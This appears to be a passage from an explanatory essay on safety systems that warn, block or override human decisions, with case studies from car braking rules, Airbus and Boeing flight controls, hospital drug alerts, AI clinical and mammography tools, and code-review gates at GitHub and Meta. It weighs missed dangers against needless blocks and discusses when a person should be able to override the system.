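$$333\,q > (1-q) \times 1, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.3\%$$

Braking prevents another 667 units of harm but costs 9 more when it is needless, so it is better than a warning when

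$$667\,q > (1-q) \times 9, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 1.3\%$$

When the chance that a danger is real is between 0.3% and 1.3%, the car should only warn the driver. Warnings will prevent only a third of the harm from the real dangers in that range, and almost none of it if they become so frequent that drivers ignore them.

Better sensors are the only remedy that can reduce both kinds of error. In the bell-curve example, the gap between the curves would have to grow by about 40% for the guardian to keep catching 90% of dangers while half of its blocks were right. How much a second sensor helps depends on how the designers combine it with the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 95% of obstacles and report an obstacle that isn't there 1% of the time. If their errors are independent and the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, needless braking falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the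 car misses nearly 10% of obstacles, compared with 5% for either sensor alone.

The Philadelphia crash was a miss of this kind, because the Ford's camera had not confirmed what its radar probably detected. Software updates can involve the same trade-off. A drop in complaints about Teslas doesn't show whether the cars became better at recognising obstacles or slower to brake for anything doubtful.

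### The American braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 for automatic emergency braking, leaves carmakers less room to trade off missed hazards against needless braking. A car must not touch the vehicle ahead in any test run. It must stop by itself for a stationary vehicle from speeds up to 50 mph. In tests from 43 to 62 mph, a robot also presses the brake moderately one second after the warning, as an attentive driver might.

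The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* also includes two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate, the kind used to cover holes in roadworks, which reflects radar but is harmless. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two cars parked about 4.5 m apart. The car must not brake by an extra 0.25 g or more in either test, which would be enough to slow it by about 5 mph every second.

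These tests catch gross faults, but they can't show how often a car will brake for nothing on real roads. They take place in daylight, on a dry and even surface. To show with 95% confidence that a system brakes needlessly in fewer than 1 in 110,000 safe situations, engineers would need about 330,000 varied test runs without a failure. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are not comprehensive. It planned to deal with other cases through defect investigations and recalls. Carmakers have already recalled cars for unwanted braking.

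The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, petitioned NHTSA to relax its automatic emergency braking standard. It argued that a car can avoid all contact at high speed only by braking earlier, on weaker evidence. In the group's simulation of one test, in which a child steps out from behind parked cars, the car had about 0.35 seconds to react. If a car brakes that suddenly when it doesn't need to, a human driver behind it may be unable to stop. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians who change course. The Alliance's *Statement on NHTSA's Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024) quotes the group's earlier prediction that driving under the standard would become "unpredictable, erratic".

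Toyota and Volkswagen wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 6 mph. NHTSA refused, estimating that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death each year among pedestrians alone. It called fears of needless braking speculative because the companies had no data showing an increase.

The carmakers are right that catching more dangers with the same sensors means more needless braking. In the bell-curve example, raising the share of dangers caught from 90% to 99% multiplies needless blocks by 13. NHTSA nevertheless assumed that needless braking would be as common under the standard as it is in current cars, which is plausible only if detection improves. Detection had been improving. In an IIHS test at 43 mph, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models.

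NHTSA's conclusion also has a large margin for error. The agency estimated the standard's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so harm from extra needless braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded what was left. That seems very unlikely, given how few crashes the Honda and Tesla investigations found.

The standard also bans an off switch for ordinary drivers. Police cars may have one, and carmakers may let the system turn off in certain modes, such as towing. The carmakers offered Volkswagen's European data as evidence that a switch would do little harm. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers are different. The data do support the carmakers' claim, but only for systems that rarely brake needlessly. If braking became as erratic as the carmakers predicted, many more drivers would use the switch.

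The standard is now in doubt. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the Alliance challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and that the court suspended the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. It explained in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called this "an unnecessary delay".

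The 2029 deadline remains the law until NHTSA finalises the change. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers now fit automatic emergency brakes to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary agreement. The delay therefore affects how well the brakes must work at higher speeds and in the dark, not whether new cars have them. NHTSA has also asked carmakers and the public for data on needless braking, which neither side had when they argued about it in 2024.

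## Who should prevail when the human and the guardian disagree?

People should usually be able to override a guardian they have left switched on, because most blocks are needless when dangers are rare, and the person often knows something the guardian can't detect. A block that nobody can override is defensible when the guardian detects the danger reliably, the harm would be severe and irreversible, stopping the action is safe, and the person has too little time to reconsider.

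### From a warning to a hard block

A warning tells people about a danger and lets them carry on. A *soft block* stops the action until the person overrides it, and a *hard block* allows no override. A guardian can also take a middle course by making the override slow or awkward. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital system, describes a "nearly hard stop", which blocks a prescription unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs it. Usage varies, and *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also calls a block hard if the person can lift it by calling a pharmacist or specialist.

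| Response | What the person must do to go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing | A lane departure warning |
| Soft block | Confirm the action or push harder | The bank limit on a Boeing 777 |
| Nearly hard block | Give an accepted reason or persuade someone else | A drug block tested in Philadelphia |
| Hard block | Nothing will work | The bank limit on an Airbus A330 |

A warning suits decisions that depend on context, such as whether a patient needs two drugs that interact. But people learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong.

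A soft block, which asks for confirmation, works better against slips (actions people didn't intend) than against mistaken beliefs. A programmer who types the wrong folder name into a delete command will probably notice when asked to confirm it, but one who wrongly believes that nobody needs the folder will confirm. A hard block, which the programmer can't override, stops both deletions. It is most useful when people are startled or under stress, because they may then do the wrong thing while certain that it is right.

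Accountability is a reason to let the human override the guardian. People can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they could have changed it, so the maker of a block that users can't override takes on responsibility that would otherwise be the user's. But if people have no realistic chance of using an override, they are left with the blame for an outcome they couldn't control.

### When does an override help?

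An override helps if people use it on the right blocks. The guardian in the previous section blocked 9 dangerous actions and about 4,000 safe ones in every million. Suppose again that a needless block does one unit of harm and a miss does 1,000. If nobody can override the guardian, its needless blocks do 4,000 units of harm. If people override 90% of the needless blocks and 10% of the correct ones, the total falls to 1,300. But if they can't tell needless blocks from correct ones and override half of each, it rises to 6,500.

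As before, let $q$ be the chance that a blocked action is dangerous, $M$ the cost of a miss and $N$ the cost of a needless block. Let $r$ be the share of correct blocks that people override, and $s$ the share of needless ones. On average, an override adds $q\,r\,M$ in harm and saves $(1-q)\,s\,N$, so a hard block is better when

$$q\,r\,M > (1-q)\,s\,N$$

Reliable detection raises $q$, severe harm raises $M$, and a safe fallback lowers $N$. When people have no time to judge, $r$ and $s$ are about equal and cancel out, leaving only the condition for blocking at all. Any block worth imposing is then worth making hard. The calculation does not include any value in letting people decide for themselves.

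### Airbus and Boeing

Airliners have used both kinds of block for decades. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus's computers normally prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g, or raising the nose far enough to cause a stall, in which the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. Boeing has traditionally designed its aircraft to resist such commands but let the pilot override the resistance. When a 777 banks past about 35 degrees, its control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who turns it harder can bank further.

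Airbus's limits help a pilot who has to react at once. To avoid a hill, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the plane is to a stall. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers didn't foresee. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a dive over the Pacific at about 5 g, twice what an Airbus would allow, and landed the damaged aircraft safely. They may not have needed to pull so hard, though, and limits like Airbus's might have prevented the dive.

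Airbus's limits also depend on good data. If the sensors disagree, the aircraft can drop into a mode called alternate law, which has fewer protections. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost the stall protection that would probably have prevented its crash. The confused pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

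### Qantas Flight 72

A guardian can also overrule a pilot who is right. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that supply its flight data began sending out false spikes. Some of these were in the readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down to correct an angle that was not too steep. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but for about two seconds it had no effect.

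The command pitched the aircraft down and threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of Australia's accident investigators. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Within three minutes the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply. It then stayed in alternate law, and the captain flew it by hand to the nearest suitable airport.

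The computers had a safeguard against a faulty unit. They compared all three angle readings, and if one of the two they normally used differed from the others, they relied on a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike could get through if it came just as the 1.2 seconds ended.

The investigators found that the crew had shown sound judgement. Airbus first told crews to switch off any unit with this fault, then rewrote the software. The ATSB explains that the new version has no 1.2-second delay, and that if a unit's angle readings oscillate, the computers ignore its air data for the rest of the flight.

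Airbus fixed the detection and kept the hard limits, which seems right. The flaw had caused a false pitch-down on only one flight in 28 million flight hours by the A330 and its sister model, the A340. An override that the captain had to find and switch on would also have come too late, because the command lasted less than two seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people within five months. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, while a pilot flew by hand. The MAX's larger engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow, and FAA (2022) explains that MCAS moved the stabiliser to restore the required feel. MCAS was therefore not quite a guardian, and it did not set a hard limit on what the pilot could do.

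MCAS relied on a single angle sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a repairer had miscalibrated that sensor, so MCAS pushed the nose down even though nothing was wrong with the pilot's flying. The captain could bring the nose back up with a switch on the control column, but MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after each use. Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

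The crew of Flight 610 had an override. On the aircraft's previous flight, another captain had stopped the nose-down commands by switching off the automatic trim, according to AirInsight. But the Flight 610 crew first had to work out what was happening, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, a figure taken from official guidance.

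Indonesian investigators also faulted the first officer for not following a checklist that could have stopped MCAS. One investigator said nine factors had to combine to cause the crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The U.S. House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, put more of the blame on Boeing and its regulator, partly for "faulty assumptions about pilot response times".

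After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. The procedure did not save Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after the power came back on. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* explains that opposing MCAS became harder and eventually impossible. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

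| MCAS before the crashes | MCAS now |
|---|---|
| Used one angle sensor | Compares two, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Could push the nose down repeatedly | Acts once each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Could move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to counter with the column alone | Stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column |

Boeing also added a monitor that shuts down false stabiliser commands, and airlines had to give pilots more training. The FAA required that safety after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

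Boeing's *737 Updates* promises that pilots "will continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time". The pilots of both lost aircraft had that ability in theory. The more important change is that pilots can now keep control by pulling back on the column, which a startled pilot would do anyway.

### A nearly hard block in two hospitals

Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard block on ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. At two Philadelphia hospitals, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to the block or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned anyone who ordered both drugs.

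When a clinician ordered the two drugs together, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, the block appeared as a window with a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around the block by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, or by calling the pharmacist.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 under usual practice (13.5%). But the hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients, warfarin for two and the antibiotic for the other two, though none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the block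 so obviously effective that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped the drug after about 26 of the 194 alerts. The block therefore changed about 85 more decisions, or about 21 for each delay. If a delay were as harmful as a serious bleed, the block would have been worthwhile only if more than about one in 20 of those decisions prevented a serious bleed. The trial doesn't settle this, because it counted a dropped order as a success whether or not it prevented a bleed, and even if the patient needed the drug.

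The trial also doesn't prove that the pharmacist's phone call was better for patients, but it shows that even a well-established rule can have exceptions. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs afterwards, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The hospitals kept the phone call, which lets a pharmacist ask why the patient needs both. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of such systems, still cites the four delays as a reason for caution.

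### The Texas crash

A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 supports limiting the human's control. The driver of a Tesla Model 3 had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial automation, but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car reached more than 70 mph on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It continued past the end of the street into a house and killed someone inside.

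Fortune (2026) reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver also reported passing out, and the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The driver faces a manslaughter charge, Notebookcheck reports. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

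Tesla's software drove under human supervision, and the driver could override it with the accelerator. A guardian with authority over the accelerator could have limited the car's speed without needing to know why the driver was pressing the pedal. A driver who had passed out would have made no decision to respect, and the danger to other people would have justified overriding a driver who meant to speed. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 70 mph as at 30 mph, so even limiting its speed late could have made the crash less severe.

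But a guardian that cut the power completely could stop a driver from accelerating out of another vehicle's path, and a map may give the wrong speed limit. A cap of perhaps 45 mph on a 30 mph street would leave some room for emergency acceleration and map errors.

### When is a hard block defensible?

| | Reliable detection | Severe, irreversible harm | Safe fallback | Too little time to reconsider |
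|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus's stall limit | Yes, with rare failures | Yes | Usually | Often |
| MCAS before the crashes | No | Not directly | No | Sometimes |
| The drug block | Of the drug pair, but not of the patient's needs | Sometimes | No | No |
| A speed cap in Katy | Probably | Yes | Usually, if it leaves a margin | Yes |

The Airbus limit and the speed cap come closest to meeting all four conditions. MCAS mainly failed the detection and fallback conditions. It was meant to correct the feel of the controls, but a false command could crash the aircraft, which is far worse than flying without MCAS.

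The drug-block software could reliably identify which drugs a clinician had ordered, but not whether the patient needed both. A hard block is reliable enough only if the actions it stops are almost always wrong, and a correct reading from a sensor or a medical record doesn't guarantee that.

When there is time to reconsider, a second person's approval is usually better than a hard block. If a programmer tries to delete a company's only backup, a guardian could require a colleague to approve it, because the deletion is severe and irreversible and waiting an hour rarely does much harm. The colleague could catch a mistaken belief that the programmer wouldn't notice if asked to confirm, and could still approve the deletion if the law required the company to erase the data.

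### The objection from paternalism

A hard block that prevents harm on average may still wrong the person it stops. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. On this view, a guardian may warn people about risks to themselves but must let them take those risks.

Mill allowed an exception that fits guardians well. If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and a bystander has no time to warn them, the bystander may pull them back. The person doesn't want to fall into the river, so this hardly interferes with their liberty. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought that a person who knows the risk should be free to cross. The same reasoning supports a soft block, which stops someone who may not have noticed the danger and lets them continue once they have.

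The objection to blocking is weak when the danger is mainly to others, as with an airline pilot or someone speeding through a residential street. It is strongest when an informed adult is taking a personal risk, such as investing their own savings in a risky company. In medicine, a hard block on the doctor also takes the decision away from the patient, who may understand that taking two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding and still want both.

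A manufacturer that fears lawsuits may set the guardian's limits too strictly, and a user can't argue with the software in the moment. A human override protects people against this and against a guardian that uses its vetoes for its own ends.

People can avoid some of this problem by setting hard limits for themselves in advance. Someone who tends to overspend could set a monthly cap that takes a day to remove. The cap would stop an impulsive purchase, but the person could remove it if they still wanted to the next day.

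## Has blocking human mistakes worked in aviation, medicine and software?

Software that intervenes when people make mistakes has saved fighter pilots from flying into the ground and has found cancers that radiologists missed. It has probably also reduced outages at Meta. In Kenyan clinics, a similar tool improved clinicians' decisions, but a randomised trial did not find that it made patients healthier.

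These systems have very different powers. The jet's system takes over the controls, the software systems block a change until the programmer gives a reason, and the medical systems only make a clinician look again.

### Pulling up a fighter jet

Three quarters of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated on a target for too long. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the jet up. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014.

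Auto GCAS predicts where the jet would go if it began its escape now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up, and acts when that path comes too close to the ground. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details* explains that engineers model the escape from flight tests or simulations. A simpler system would extend the jet's current path and act a fixed time before impact.

A rough calculation shows why this is better. If a jet is diving at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$, and the pull-up bends its path upwards with acceleration $a$, then

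$$\text{height lost} = \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

A jet flying at 250 m/s that pulls up with an acceleration of 40 m/s² loses about 460 m of altitude recovering from a 45-degree dive, so it must start pulling up 2.6 seconds before it would hit the ground. In a 10-degree dive it loses only 24 m, and half a second is enough. A system that always acted at 2.6 seconds would interrupt the shallow dive two seconds too early, but always waiting until half a second would be far too late in the steep dive. A banked or inverted jet also has to roll level first, and in the steep dive it loses another 180 m for each second it spends rolling.

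The designers ranked avoiding the ground last of the system's three main requirements. According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*, the system does nothing unless it can confirm that the danger is real and that acting would help. Fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose, so an over-cautious system would keep interrupting them until they switched it off. A needless climb could also distract or disorient them.

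This ranking suits Auto GCAS because the system loses little by waiting, even though it seems to conflict with the earlier rule that a guardian should act on weak evidence when a miss is far worse than a needless block. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by the last possible moment is almost certainly in trouble, and the sky above is nearly always clear. A car's automatic emergency brakes have neither advantage, because the driver may be about to swerve and another car may be close behind.

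Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the latest count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Popular Science reports that in two of the F-16 cases, about six months apart over Nevada, the pilot had passed out and would almost certainly have died otherwise. Cases like these are strong evidence even without a comparison group, though some of the other pilots might have recovered in time by themselves.

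The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. If so, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The FAA VAIL project reports that the F-16 has had no such crash since it got the system. This can be true only of jets fitted with the system, because two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had barely begun installing it.

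A count of saves also leaves out needless pull-ups, which are the main drawback. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), a report on a NASA version for light aircraft, uses a fairer test that measures both how well the system protects the aircraft and how often it is a nuisance. F-16 pilots can override the system if a pull-up is needless, according to Defence Blog.

### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

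Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means that the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before going on, but doesn't have to change anything.

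Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate in a yellow alert and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

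*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the model ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have given. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

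| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (6% increase to 17% reduction) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (3% increase to 11% reduction) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

*Figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

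In the later period, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. It had much less effect in the first month, when clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. At the start, 35–40% of their visits ended that way, about the same share as for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts.

Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it. Penda had also made the software much faster during the first month, so the drop can't be attributed to coaching alone.

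The engineers needed several attempts to get the alert threshold right. Early versions gave red alerts when the notes lacked details of a patient's history that Penda's clinicians did not normally record, so the engineers made the rule more lenient. Penda also considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

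Visits took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool also missed many errors. The doctors on the panel found a treatment error 34% of the time when its final rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red.

Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response to some part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for clinicians without the tool. This is encouraging after the fall in detection rates at the Polish colonoscopy centres, although nobody tested these clinicians with the tool switched off. They may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer red responses. The panel saw only the notes, so some of the improvement could be in the writing rather than the care.

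Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients. When called about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that measured patients' health more carefully. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics and counted treatment failures within 14 days, including unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

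Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The mix of clinics differed between the groups, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this adjusted figure as a "23% decrease", which doesn't show that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

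The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could not reliably detect a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large reduction in errors may prevent few bad outcomes.

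The trial did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' decisions. Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice to follow or reject the advice was justified only 28% of the time.

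The advice was therefore usually better than the clinicians' response to it. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached its clinicians in the earlier study. Coaching might have helped patients more, but pressure to obey would also make clinicians more likely to follow the few bad alerts.

Part of the case for using AI Consult is its price of four cents per patient. At the trial's central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each failure would cost about $8 in model fees, though the true benefit could be zero. The $8 excludes clinicians' time, but the median visit in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups.

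### A second look at mammograms

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In the PRAIM study, radiologists at 12 sites could use an AI system made by the company Vara (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

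In Vara's system, the radiologist first reads the scan without any suspicious region marked. If the radiologist calls the scan normal but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Screened with the AI available to at least one radiologist | 260,739 |
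| AI rated the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called the scan normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

The alert appeared for one woman in 117, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a high rate for something this rare. The burden on the women was also fairly low. Of those called back after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all those called back in the AI group. The other 337 women called back after an alert went through further tests and worry without having cancer. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on scans it left unclassified.

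Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. It is also unclear how many of the women benefited, because 61 of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Finding it can lead to treatment the woman didn't need.

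The study's overall result raises the same doubt. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while calling back about the same number of women. But detection rose 68% for ductal carcinoma in situ and only 8% for invasive cancers, and the 8% increase was not statistically significant. Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check this over two to three years of follow-up.

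The overall comparison is weaker evidence than the count of alerts. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for scans it had already labelled normal, so the two groups of scans differed. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

Radiologists see those "normal" labels in their list before they read the scan, so the labels can discourage a careful look, whereas the safety net leaves radiologists to search unaided. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labeled "normal", but still found 20 cancers among those scans.

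### Stopping leaked passwords

Programmers sometimes leave a password or an access key in code that they upload to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Attackers can find and use such secrets within seconds. GitHub's *push protection* scans the code during the upload and blocks the upload if the code contains a recognisable secret. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) explains that the programmer can remove the secret or bypass the block by giving a reason, for example that the key is only for testing.

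GitHub (2022) launched the feature with only 69 types of secret, which it chose because software could identify them accurately. The company had also changed the format of its own keys to make them easier to recognise, and worked with other companies that issue keys. Most systems that block human mistakes can't make the dangers easier to detect in this way.

In 2024, GitHub switched the block on by default for public code, and it has since stopped millions of secrets from leaking. GitHub reports several blocks a minute, which would come to a few million a year, but more than 39 million secrets still leaked across the site in 2024. Those could be secrets that the block doesn't cover, that programmers chose to upload anyway, or that were in code where the block was off.

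A bypass rate would help tell these apart, but GitHub does not appear to publish one for the whole site. Each organisation can see how many of its own secrets were blocked or bypassed, according to GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*. Researchers at North Carolina State University found that 75% of the secrets GitHub's scanner reported were real, compared with 46% for the next best tool. That study covered everything the scanner reported, so the share of real secrets among blocked uploads could be higher.

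### Holding back risky code at Meta

Meta reports that it used to block changes to much of its code during busy periods such as the Christmas shopping season, because most serious outages begin with a change. It now gives each change a risk score and holds back only the riskiest. The score depends partly on which files the change modifies, whether those files have caused outages before, and how experienced the programmer is with them.

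When the score blocks a change, the programmer can reduce the risk, wait until the freeze ends, or give a reason for going ahead, which a manager may need to approve. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happened in two busy periods.

| | July | Winter holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Changes blocked at first | 26% | 16% |
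| Changes that went ahead after the programmer gave a reason | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| Share of blocks bypassed | About a third | About a third |

Programmers made 42% more changes over the winter holidays than in the same period a year earlier, yet outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two thirds. The comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to the score, because Meta's testing, staff and products may also have changed during the year.

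The risk score works better than the method it replaced, in which experts listed the files they considered dangerous. On past data, the experts' lists would have blocked 27% of changes and caught 38% of outages. Blocking the same number of changes by risk score would have caught 61% of outages.

Later versions of Meta's risk score are probably better. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, 2024) found that a simple statistical model caught 28% of outages by blocking the riskiest 10% of changes. A language model that Meta had trained on past changes caught about 42%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives 60% as an example of what the score can now catch when blocking the same share of changes. Meta also uses the score to decide which changes, including those written by AI, qualify for automated review.

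Even at 60%, most blocks would be unnecessary. If one change in 1,000 causes a serious outage, only about one block in 170 would prevent one. The company can tolerate this because it blocks this many changes only in sensitive periods, and most changes can wait a few days. A guardian that blocks 16% of changes also gives programmers more freedom than a complete freeze. Meta (2025) reports that during one sensitive period in 2024, programmers made more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped.

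### What the successes share

| System | Harm it looks for | How often it interrupts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Flying into the ground | Only at the last moment | 13 F-16 pilots saved |
| AI Consult | Almost any clinical error | Some part of the notes first gets a red alert in 35–45% of visits | Better decisions, no proven benefit to patients |
| PRAIM safety net | Breast cancer | 0.9% of women screened | 204 cancers found after alerts |
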